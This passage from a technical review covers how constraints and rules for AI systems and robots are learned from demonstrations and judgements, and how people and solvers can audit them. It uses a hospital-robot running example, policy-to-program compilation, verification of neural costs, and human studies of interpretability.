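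The learned rubrics' advantage over the reward model is much smaller for safety. All five safety scores are consistent with a set of 80 pairs, which would make the lead only five pairs. The learned rubrics also fall well short of human rubrics, which Sun and colleagues say are better at capturing rare, high-stakes distinctions such as when to refuse. This may be partly because the training data covered general questions, code, science and several languages but had no separate safety category.

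GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on safety pairs fell by 11 points when it judged them using rubrics it had written itself. *C2* (2026) also found that a reward model got worse when it used its own rubrics. The paper's remedy is to train the model on both helpful and misleading rubrics.

### The same words, different verdicts

Unlike a rule such as "stay below 100 km/h", a principle such as "avoid encouraging harm" can lead to different verdicts depending on who applies it, because a language model has to decide what counts as encouragement and harm. Facets on a model's activations determine the verdict by arithmetic, but people may not know what the facets mean.

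Findeis and colleagues gave three judges the same list of principles, learned from the reversed labels. GPT-4o, which had helped create the list, agreed with 70.0% of the labels, while Claude 3 Opus agreed with 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku with 59.7%. Mu and colleagues found larger differences on their yes-or-no propositions, where average accuracy rose from 43.8% with the smallest of four graders to 93.6% with the largest. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may apply principles more consistently.

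Some methods make the dependence on a model explicit. In *CDRRM* (2026), a learned reward function takes the prompt, the two answers and the rubric as inputs. The rubric is readable, but a neural network still combines it with the answers. Editing a principle changes the network's input, and only testing can show how the verdicts will change.

### Compiling a policy into a program

One response is to give the language model only narrow questions and leave everything else to ordinary code. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) does this by turning a written policy into a Python program. One of its policies is that a support agent should escalate a case when a customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. A model can judge whether two messages are about the same problem, while code does the counting and applies the threshold.

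The search for a program starts with the whole policy as a single question. In each of up to eight rounds, a strong language model traces the program's mistakes to a question or a line of code and revises the program. Other models then generate cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy. A "teacher" model reads the full policy and labels each case, which joins the training data only if the teacher's label matches the intended label.

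The table compares a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, with and without the compiled program. The last column gives the result when the larger GPT-5.5 reads the whole policy and reasons about it at length.

| Task | Small model, whole policy | Small model, compiled program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a critic of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Decide whether an agent escalated correctly | 56% | 82% | 89% |
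| Check a research plan | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Identify the parts of a screen a user means | 38% | 78% | 82% |

The programs thus brought a cheap model close to a much more expensive one on three of the four tasks. They also gave more consistent verdicts. Mazza and Levi ran each system five times on the screen task. The verdict changed between runs in 5–7% of cases with two open-weight models running the program, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this difference may come from switching off extended reasoning in the open-weight models, since the comparison does not separate that effect from the program's.

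A compiled program records the answer to every narrow question, so an engineer can trace a wrong verdict to a particular answer or line of code. But a model still answers those questions, and the program can only be as faithful to the policy as the teacher's interpretation of it. The check on invented cases is also limited, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, invents and labels them. If it misinterprets a clause the same way in both steps, the check won't catch the mistake.

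None of the four policies was about harmful content. SCOPE also starts from a policy that people have written, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI is designed to recover one from judgements. A developer could in principle compile a recovered list into a program, but the program would enforce the list's errors, including a preference for redundant answers.

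## What happens when the examples fit several rules

Suppose a robot learns which floors to avoid by watching porters in a hospital. Floors may be wet or dry, and crowded or empty. The porters walk only on dry, empty floor, and they give up a shortcut that is both wet and crowded. The robot can infer that dry, empty floor is allowed and that wet, crowded floor is forbidden. It has no direct evidence about the other two kinds of floor, so four rule sets fit:

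| Rule set | Wet, empty floor | Dry, crowded floor |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid floor that is wet and crowded at once | allowed | allowed |
| Avoid wet floor | forbidden | allowed |
| Avoid crowded floor | allowed | forbidden |
| Avoid wet floor and avoid crowded floor | forbidden | forbidden |

When several constraint sets fit the same demonstrations, the problem is called *underdetermination*. If one porter crosses a wet, empty floor, two of the four rule sets are left: "avoid floor that is wet and crowded at once" and "avoid crowded floor". A trip across dry, crowded floor would then leave only the first. Without these two trips, a thousand more along the usual corridors might not rule out any of the four.

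Each kind of situation that the demonstrations don't settle doubles the number of rule sets that fit them. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 kinds of situation. Even if the demonstrations settle 1,000 of them, the other 24 leave about 17 million possible rule sets.

### Four learners on the same floor

Until a porter crosses a wet, empty floor, the robot's verdict on it depends on the learning method.

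When the examples fit several rules, the rule a neural network learns depends on where the learner has been during training. The simplest possible network is a weighted sum of "wet" and "crowded" plus a constant. With Kim and colleagues' labels, it is trained to output −1 for the porters' dry, empty floor and 1 for the learner's wet, crowded floor. The smallest weights that fit are 1 for each feature, with a constant of −1. Wet, empty floor then scores 0, halfway between safe and forbidden. A larger network could give wet, empty floor almost any score, depending on its random starting weights. But if the learner's practice runs cross wet, empty floor and no porter's run does, all those steps get the label 1 and the network learns to forbid it.

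"Avoid wet floor" and "avoid crowded floor" are equally short, so a learner that prefers the shortest rule chooses between them by however it breaks ties. If the "minimum" constraint set that Liu and colleagues, among others, look for is the one that forbids as little as possible, the rule is instead "avoid floor that is both wet and crowded". That rule allows wet, empty floor but is longer, so the most permissive rule here is not the shortest.

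The convex safe set of Lindner and colleagues forbids wet, empty floor. Each porter is represented by two numbers, the share of time spent on wet floor and the share spent on crowded floor. Both are zero for every porter, so the convex hull is the single point (0, 0). After one porter spends 20% of a trip on wet, empty floor, the robot may spend up to 20% of its time on wet floor, but it still may not enter a crowd.

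A Bayesian learner gives each rule set a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. If the porters never had reason to use the two unknown kinds of floor, four equally likely rule sets stay equally likely, and the probability that wet, empty floor is forbidden is 50%. If those routes were attractive, avoiding them is evidence that they are forbidden. Suppose that, with both kinds allowed, a porter would stay on dry, empty floor on 60% of trips, and use wet, empty floor on 20% and dry, crowded floor on 20%. After one trip that stays on dry, empty floor, the probability that wet, empty floor is forbidden is 56%. After ten such trips it is 94%. One trip across wet, empty floor would reduce that probability to zero.

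### What demonstrations can settle

Chou and colleagues express the reasoning about the shortcut as a precise mathematical problem. They divide the space of situations into cells and solve for a number for each cell, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The numbers must add up to 0 along a demonstrated path and to at least 1 along any better path that the expert could physically have taken, since that path must break a rule somewhere.

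If a better path crosses three cells that no expert entered, seven combinations of unsafe cells would explain why the expert avoided it. A cell is certain to be unsafe only if every combination that fits the examples includes it. This happens, for example, when it is the only unvisited cell on some better path. Such cells are guaranteed to be in the true unsafe region, though they may cover little of it. A second task can help if its best path crosses only one of the three cells.

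For soft constraints, Kim and colleagues work out how many experts would identify one cost function. An expert who could get more reward without the constraint uses up the whole budget, so its occupancy measure lies on the constraint's flat boundary. The difference between two such experts' occupancy measures is a direction along the boundary, and the cost function must be perpendicular to every such direction. Their Lemma 3.2 therefore assumes as many experts as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its own reward and none a mixture of the others. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, that means 400 experts for a single linear constraint. Small problems can need fewer. For example, with one state, three actions and one limit, the possible policies form a triangle, and two different experts on the boundary are enough to determine the boundary line.

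The lemma also requires each expert to take every action at least occasionally. That excludes most hard constraints, because an expert who obeys one never takes a forbidden action. For hard constraints, the evidence has to come cell by cell, as in Chou and colleagues' puzzle.

Neither approach can recover a constraint from examples in which it never binds. If every van in a set of recordings is stuck in traffic at 40 km/h, the recordings look the same whether the speed limit is 50 km/h, 80 km/h or absent.

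### How constraints blur the reward

When a constraint does bind, an observer can learn less about the reward from the agent's behavior. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and must infer the reward. In its example, an agent chooses between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 2, and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly.

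This agent would take the second action 88% of the time without the limit, but takes it only 75% of the time with the limit. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the second action is worth at least 1.10 more than the first, because any larger advantage produces the same behaviour. An observer who doesn't know about it would conclude that the advantage is exactly 1.10, and would wrongly expect the agent to keep taking the second action 75% of the time if the limit were lifted.

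Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. With the same kind of bonus for randomness, the rewards that explain an expert's behaviour are

$$r = r_0 + u + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \xi_i\, c_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Here r₀ is a reward that would explain the behaviour without constraints, and u stands for changes that never affect behaviour, such as adding the same amount to every reward. The sum runs over the *active* constraints, those whose budgets the expert uses up. Each active constraint adds another direction in which the reward can change without affecting the expert's behaviour.

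The ambiguity is worse if the observer knows neither the reward nor the constraints. The 75% in the example could come from an advantage of 1.10 with no limit, or from any larger advantage with a limit. For this reason, Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward and learn only one constraint. They also expect that if the expert is mediocre, their method would learn constraints that make the expert's behaviour optimal. A robot watching a porter who takes a long route because he doesn't know the building could therefore learn a rule that does not exist.

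Outside knowledge can remove some of the ambiguity about the reward. Suppose there are three actions, the limit applies only to the second, and the designer knows that only the first earns anything. The designer can then recover the reward exactly from the expert's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for such cases, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the constraints' cost functions. It checks that no reward the designer considers possible can be formed by combining the constraints' costs with changes to the reward that never affect behaviour.

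### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues argue that identifying the exact constraint is too strict a goal, because a robot needs correct costs only in the places its tasks will tempt it to go. They ask instead how many tasks an algorithm must see before it can judge every candidate cost function accurately. The tasks must come at random from one source, and there must be a finite number of candidates, |F|. Leaving out a constant, a sufficient number of tasks is

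$$\ln\!\left(\frac{|F|}{\delta}\right)\times\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure, T is the length of a run, and ε is the acceptable error in each candidate's average excess cost over a run. The form of the constraint affects only the first factor, through the number of candidates. With a 5% probability of failure, it works out as follows:

| Candidates | How many there are | First factor |
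|---|---|---|
| 3 rules chosen from a list of 100 | 161,700 | 15.0 |
| 3 rules chosen from a list of 1,000 | about 166 million | 21.9 |
| Any subset of a list of 100 rules | about 10³⁰ | 72.3 |
| A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each | at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ | about 22,000 |

Allowing any subset of the 100 rules requires nearly five times as many tasks as choosing three. If the list is ten times as long but only three rules are still chosen, the number of tasks increases by less than half. By this measure, a long list of possible rules requires relatively few extra tasks as long as only a few rules can apply at once.

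The number of tasks is the first factor multiplied by the second. If the acceptable error averages 0.1 per step, the second factor is 400, and the product is about 6,000 tasks for three rules chosen from 100 and 29,000 for any subset of the 100.

The formula gives an upper bound, so in practice far fewer tasks may be enough. Kim and colleagues' network roughly recovered their maze from ten tasks. The bound is especially loose when calculated by counting the settings of a network's weights, because a great many settings compute almost the same function.

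Like Kim and colleagues' other guarantees, this one requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If the hospital has four rules and the algorithm considers only sets of three, no number of tasks will correct the mistake. A short list of candidates is therefore an advantage only if the designer has good reason to believe it includes the true rule.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how few demonstrations an algorithm can need when the possible rules are correctly restricted. They gave their algorithm the formula of each constraint with one number missing, and a single demonstration by a simulated machine. The algorithm recovered the number exactly for a quadcopter (64) and almost exactly for a running robot (−2.98, where the true value was −3). For a four-legged robot it found −2.05 instead of −3, which would forbid about one unit of safe ground. They link this error to a demonstration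 that was further from optimal.

### How each form goes wrong

The same lack of evidence leads to different mistakes in different forms of constraint:

| Form | Typical failure | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network whose learner explores widely | Forbids everything the experts did not do | The robot refuses all wet floor and all crowded floor |
| Neural network with no data near the situation | Extrapolates arbitrarily | The verdict on wet, empty floor changes when the engineer retrains the network |
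| List of forbidden places | Contains false entries | The list includes a safe corridor that no porter needed |
| Convex safe set | Forbids any new mix of features | The robot may not enter even a small crowd |
| Readable rule | Is clear but uses the wrong feature | "Avoid yellow signs" |

The blanket prohibition produced the false walls in Kim and colleagues' maze. This kind of prohibition is common because training usually rewards some randomness, which gives the learner at least a small chance of visiting every reachable state. False entries in a list, such as the safe tiles that MOCI marked as forbidden, have a similar cause.

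The failure in the last row of the table is the most dangerous. If the cleaners put a yellow sign beside every wet floor in the recordings, "avoid yellow signs" fits as well as "avoid wet floor", but a robot following the sign rule can drive over a fresh spill that nobody has marked. The other failures in the table mostly delay the robot. Baert and colleagues' decision trees had a related problem, since rules that described how the experts happened to move transferred badly to new tasks. A network can also learn to rely on the yellow signs, because the recordings never show signs and wet floors separately. To separate the two rules, someone has to record a sign on dry floor or a wet floor without a sign.

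### More tasks and better use of the data

Varied tasks address the cause of the problem. Kim and colleagues, in their version for several tasks, first discard every candidate cost function under which any demonstrated expert would be over budget. One porter with an errand in a wet, empty ward is enough to eliminate every candidate that forbids such trips. But tasks that differ only in which dry corridor the porter uses don't eliminate any more candidates.

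If new tasks are not available, an engineer can at least stop treating all of the learner's steps as unsafe. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is a general technique for data in which some examples are known to belong to one class and the rest could belong to either. Here the expert's steps are known to be safe, and the learner's steps are a mixture of safe and unsafe. Given an estimate of the safe share, the algorithm can subtract that part and learn from the rest.

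Suppose the learner takes 100 steps: 50 on dry, empty floor, 30 on wet, crowded floor and 20 on wet, empty floor. Given an estimate that 50% are safe, the algorithm removes the 50 steps that look like the porters' and treats the rest as forbidden. That is better than treating all 100 as forbidden. But if wet, empty floor is safe, the correct estimate is 70%. The technique normally assumes that the known examples are typical of their class, so it would look for 70 steps on dry, empty floor and find only 50. It therefore corrects mistakes about places the experts visited but cannot determine whether wet, empty floor is safe.

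### Probabilities over constraints

Bayesian methods can use other kinds of evidence. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) add runs that break the rules and ask a person to sort all the runs into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Each feature has a switch for whether it is a constraint and a weight for how bad a violation is. The algorithm changes one switch or one weight at a time. It keeps any change that makes the person's grouping more probable, and occasionally keeps one that makes it less probable so that it does not get stuck. It does not need to train a new policy after each change, which is the slow part of most other methods.

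An ordinary comparison shows which of two runs is better but not by how much, so a scratched door and an injured patient could look equally serious. The person therefore also specifies how large the gaps between groups are, for example that the gap between good and bad is twice the gap between bad and very bad. Papadimitriou and Brown report that their method infers constraints of different severity more accurately than earlier methods. Their tests include a simulated point that has to pass two forbidden regions with true penalties of 10 and 100.

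In the hospital, a single run across wet, empty floor would provide the missing evidence if it were sorted into the right group. But someone has to produce runs that may be unsafe, at least in simulation. The learned constraints are also penalties, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The algorithm returns only the most probable answer, so if four rule sets were equally probable, it would return one without indicating the tie.

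Keeping the whole distribution shows that several rule sets are tied, but someone still has to decide how the robot should act on it. If the robot obeyed every sampled constraint, as in the variational method, it would soon be avoiding all wet floor and all crowded floor, which is the strictest of the four rule sets. A distribution is more useful if it guides the choice of the next demonstration.

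### Choosing the next demonstration

The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* looks for the trip that would be most informative. It assumes that the demonstrator takes a short, smooth path around obstacles, and it knows the equations of motion. Each round has five steps:

1. Find the points where the recorded paths press against an obstacle, and estimate which way its surface faces there.
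2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points, and draw several possible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each possible constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the best path between them would probably press against that point.
5. Record a demonstration from that start to that goal, and add it to the data.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They then sampled thousands of points and counted how often each learned constraint was wrong about whether a point was safe:

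| Simulated machine | Errors, chosen demonstrations | Errors, random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle course | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle course | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle course | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |

Error rates are low for both methods partly because many of the sampled points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. Even so, choosing the demonstrations rather than picking them at random cut errors on the quadcopter by a factor of seven, mostly near the edges of obstacles, where mistakes matter most. It also did better on a real robot arm with seven joints, though the researchers did not calculate error rates there.

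The starts and goals may be unsafe, because the algorithm requires an estimated safety probability of only 55% for most of them and only 30% for some. That risk is acceptable in simulation or if a human demonstrator can refuse, but not if a machine starts there automatically.

When there are several constraints, this algorithm replaces them with their maximum and learns that single function. The chosen demonstrations therefore show where the robot may go but not which rule forbids the other areas. To separate "avoid wet floor" from "avoid yellow signs", the algorithm would need both features as inputs and a demonstration in which they differ.

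### Imagined shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues' method is for cases where nobody can provide new demonstrations. It uses the expert's recordings to learn a model of how actions change the machine's state, then generates shortcuts in that model, so no real machine has to break a rule to produce training data. The algorithm takes 24 consecutive recorded steps, randomly alters the actions in 64 different ways, and uses the model to predict the results. It keeps the altered versions with a higher predicted reward than the expert's own actions, counting the reward expected after those steps.

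If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every version the algorithm keeps must break a rule somewhere. This extends the reasoning of Chou and colleagues to machines whose equations of motion are unknown. In the hospital, an imagined route across wet, empty floor would be evidence that the floor is off-limits only if the route saved the porter time.

The predictions are not exact, so Zhang and colleagues checked them on five simulated robots whose true constraints they knew. Between 92% and 100% of the shortcuts the algorithm kept did break a rule.

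A second part of the training uses optimality conditions similar to those of Papadimitriou and Li. The expert's recorded steps should satisfy these conditions if the learned constraint is right. To see what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained constraints with only one part and with both. The table shows the share of steps that each constraint allowed in a separate set of recordings, some of which broke the rules.

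| Robot and rule | True constraint | Shortcuts only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, limit on position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With shortcuts alone, the network classified every step as forbidden. But given one forbidden state and one allowed state, it assigned the higher cost to the forbidden one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The shortcuts therefore helped it rank states by risk but not set the cutoff between allowed and forbidden. With optimality conditions alone, the cutoff was too lenient on four of the five robots, and the ranking was right only 56% of the time. With both, the ranking was right 75% of the time and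 the cutoff was much closer to the correct one.

The combined constraint was still stricter than the true one on all five robots. This may be partly because the algorithm raises the average cost of all the steps in a shortcut, including the safe ones. A quarter of the steps in the hopper's shortcuts were safe, and the hopper's learned constraint forbade more safe behaviour than any other robot's.

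Robots broke the rules 35% to 97% less often with the combined constraints than with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations. Violation rates with the combined constraints ranged from 3 steps in 1,000 for the ant with a speed limit to 74 in 1,000 for the walker. The new method needs only safe recordings to learn the constraint, but in these tests the researchers then used the riskier recordings as well to train the robots' policies.

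The method depends on a known reward, because an imagined route counts as a shortcut only if it earns more reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five robots, by a factor of about two to six. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values reduced violations on every robot, but a designer who does not know the true reward cannot do this.

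## What a person can check in each form

When the demonstrations fit several rules, the algorithm may pick the wrong one. A person who examines the learned constraint may notice the mistake, but how likely they are to notice depends on the form of the constraint and on what they are checking.

### Six auditing tasks

The table compares four forms on six tasks. It assumes that the readable rules and the facets use named features, such as speed and distance.

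| Task | Readable rules | Facets | Single neural cost function | Principles applied by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | Yes, if the list is short | The arithmetic is clear, but the purpose may not be | No | Yes |
| Predict the verdict on a new case | By hand | With a calculator | By running the network | By running the model, whose verdicts can vary |
| Find which rule blocked an action | Yes | Yes, but one facet can mix several rules | No | The model can name one, perhaps wrongly |
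| Spot a missing or wrong rule | Wrong rules more easily than missing ones | Hard | Only by testing | Wrong wording only |
| Prove a property | Usually quick | Usually quick | Possible for small networks | No |
| Change one rule | Edit the rule | Edit the facet, which may loosen several rules | Retrain and retest everything | Edit the text and retest |

An engineer can run a network on any case she thinks of, but a thousand test runs show her its verdict on only those thousand cases. If she reads a rule such as "at most 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a person", she knows its verdict for infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, including ones she never thought to test.

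Finding the rule that blocked an action gets harder once an agent has learned to avoid violations. A robot trained under a list of rules may take a detour without breaking any of them. To explain the detour, an engineer can check each step of the shorter route the robot did not take against the list. Under a soft constraint even this may fail, because the steps may use up the budget together rather than through any single step.

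### Checking a short list with a solver

Suppose an algorithm watches hospital porters and learns three rules for a robot:

- **2-metre rule:** less than 2 metres from a person, move at 0.5 m/s or slower.
- **1-metre rule:** less than 1 metre from a person, move at 1 m/s or slower.
- **Doorway rule:** in a doorway, move at 0.8 m/s or faster.

Each rule looks reasonable when read alone, and an *SMT solver* can check them together. This program takes a formula about numbers and true-or-false conditions and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

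| Check | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A situation that breaks the 1-metre rule but obeys the other two | None exists |
| Contradiction | A situation in which every speed breaks some rule | In a doorway, 1.5 metres from a person |
| Gap | A situation in which the robot obeys every rule but passes within 3 metres of a person at 2 m/s | In a corridor, 2.5 metres from a person |

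The 1-metre rule is redundant because anyone less than 1 metre away is also less than 2 metres away, where the limit is already 0.5 m/s. The rules contradict each other because the robot in the doorway would have to move at most 0.5 m/s and at least 0.8 m/s. The gap appears only because someone asked about people 3 metres away, since a solver can't find a missing rule unless a person first describes something the rules should prevent.

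A redundant rule can matter later, when other rules change. If the engineer deletes the 1-metre rule and a colleague then restricts the 2-metre rule to corridors, the robot has no speed limit near patients on the wards. A solver can catch this by comparing the old and new lists. The engineer asks it for a situation on a ward where the same action is allowed under one list and forbidden under the other. If there is none, the edit has changed nothing on the wards.

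A person can find an error the same way in the worked example in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Its six clauses are meant to forbid everything outside two boxes, but as printed they allow the point (0.1, 0.5), which is outside both. One clause applies when x is below 0.1 and the other five require x to be above 0.1, so none applies when x is exactly 0.1. The paper's general method includes the endpoints, which avoids this gap. The error hardly matters for a robot's position, but for a whole-number feature, such as the number of people in a room, it could leave a common situation not covered by any clause.

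Each check covers only one moment. A robot that is 2.01 metres from a person and moving at 2 m/s obeys all three rules, but it can't slow to 0.5 m/s within the next centimetre. To prove that the robot can always obey the rules, the solver also needs the robot's equations of motion.

### Verifying a neural cost

Solvers can also prove properties of neural networks. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check.

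Suppose a tiny cost network forbids speed v at distance d from a person whenever

$$\max(0,\,v-0.5)-\max(0,\,d-1) > 0.$$

A solver can prove that this network forbids every speed above 0.5 m/s within 1 metre of a person, because the second term is then zero and the first is positive. If an engineer checks whether it also forbids every speed above 1 m/s within 2 metres, the solver finds a counterexample. At 1.2 m/s and 1.9 metres, the first term is 0.7 and the second is 0.9, so the network allows the speed.

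Two units have four on-off combinations, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers for neural networks, such as Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017), rule out most combinations without trying each one, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network.

For a learned cost, an engineer could use such a solver to prove that the cost never falls as speed rises, or that a small sensor error cannot turn a forbidden state into an allowed one. To do this, she needs inputs she can interpret, such as speed. If the inputs are camera pixels or a language model's activations, she can prove that small changes to one example don't change the verdict, but she can't express "a child is in the road" or "this text is harmful" as a condition on them. A proof about the cost function also doesn't cover the policy trained under it, which may still exceed its cost budget.

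### How well people judge formal specifications

Solvers need someone to state a property, but people often know what they want without being able to state it. One hope for readable rules is that a person could judge from reading them whether they guarantee acceptable behaviour. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults. The title refers to *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules such as "between steps 5 and 10, always stay more than 2 squares from red".

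Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home without meeting red players, who never moved. They also saw a specification that limited the plans the blue team could follow. They had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specifications written as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

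On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Approving an invalid specification is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check.

Translating the symbols into English did not measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. The 13 people who knew *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable to people, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its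 own authors.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. The 55 participants answered either "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Some had to support their answer with either three runs that obeyed the specification and won or one that obeyed it and lost. For some of these people, a program also rejected any run that broke the specification.

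| What participants had to do | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Also produce example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Also produce example runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Examples can also mislead, because an unsafe specification may permit thousands of winning runs, and checking three doesn't show what happens in the rest. Without feedback, 34% of the runs people produced violated the specification.

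Participants in both experiments had a harder task than reading a speed limit, because they had to consider every plan that a specification allowed and most were new to the notation. But the games were simpler than real safety checks, since everyone knew exactly what counted as losing. The results are strong evidence against relying on unaided reading to validate temporal rules, and weaker evidence about short lists of thresholds.

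Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could do the part that people did badly, by generating runs that only just satisfy a specification so that a person can judge whether these edge cases are acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses a similar exchange during learning. In its example, a user accepts a run in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. When asked whether something required is missing, the user replies that a delivery should follow every pickup. The algorithm turns this into a formula, then shows the user runs that some of the remaining candidate formulas accept and others reject.

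### Whether transparency helps people catch mistakes

Simple numerical models are easier to follow than temporal logic, but people may still miss their errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

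People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely than others to follow the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was included to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The error arose because the formula left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and studying the terms it did include may have distracted people from the odd apartment. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

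In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. Rule lists as long as the one learned from German motorways may therefore be hard for people to check. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a safety engineer with a week to study a formula might do much better.

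Two more recent studies tested a different kind of help, a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of runs agrees with a person's. The studies concern reward functions, not constraints, but their method would suit either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), all participants found it easier to choose between reward functions with the score. Most (73%) preferred to have a visualisation as well, and some found the score alone too condensed. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who had the score while setting reward weights produced better-performing reward functions and reported less mental effort.

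Such a score does not require a readable function, so it could help people check a neural cost against examples. But it can only reveal errors that affect the runs being compared, and those runs may not include a rare hazard.

### The argument over interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design. Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the features are meaningful. In data from Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predict whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

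Readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, it found mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and fixing those helped much more than changing the algorithm.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time. The algorithm behind the three rules looks for the list f that minimises

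$$\text{share of examples that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f.$$

If λ is 0.01, a rule is kept only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. That keeps the list short but could be disastrous for safety, because a rule against driving off while a patient is holding on to the robot might matter in only one example out of 10,000. To keep such a rule, a designer would have to give the mistakes it prevents far more weight than others.

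The evidence on accuracy also applies only partly to learned constraints. Anyone can compare the models' error rates on the Florida data, because those data include who was arrested. Outside simulations, an engineer usually can't tell whether a rule list is as accurate as a network, because safe demonstrations don't show what was forbidden.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both sides of the debate on public policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But they did not find interpretable models easier for people to understand, which undercuts the main reason for wanting them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that calling a method inherently interpretable is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

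Rudin's side can fairly reply that these experiments measure what people understand by reading a model, often in a few minutes. A rule list also lets a solver search for contradictions, an engineer correct one threshold, and someone new to the rules find a mistake years later. The researchers who learned the motorway formula noticed its odd clause about the right-hand lane by reading it, and they would have had trouble finding the same preference in a network's weights. The human studies therefore refute the idea that people reliably catch errors in readable rules, but they do not show that errors are equally easy to find in a network.

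### Fitting readable rules to a network

A possible compromise is to train a network and then fit a readable model to its decisions. Rudin objects that such a summary can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the network. A summary that matches 90% of the network's decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones those are. Even a summary that matches closely can give the wrong reason for the decisions. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the arrest data, so a summary could attribute a model's predictions to race even if the model never uses race.

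Agreement between a summary and the cost network is an especially poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose the network flags 40 of 10,000 recorded steps as violations. A summary that flags none would agree with the network on 99.6% of the steps but miss every violation.

Experiments on policies show how large the problem can be. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained neural policies on three games and fitted simpler models to their choices. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they fitted two models to the same policy:

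| Fitted model | Same action as the network | Reward, compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% of states | 46% |
| Logistic regression | 73% of states | 198% |

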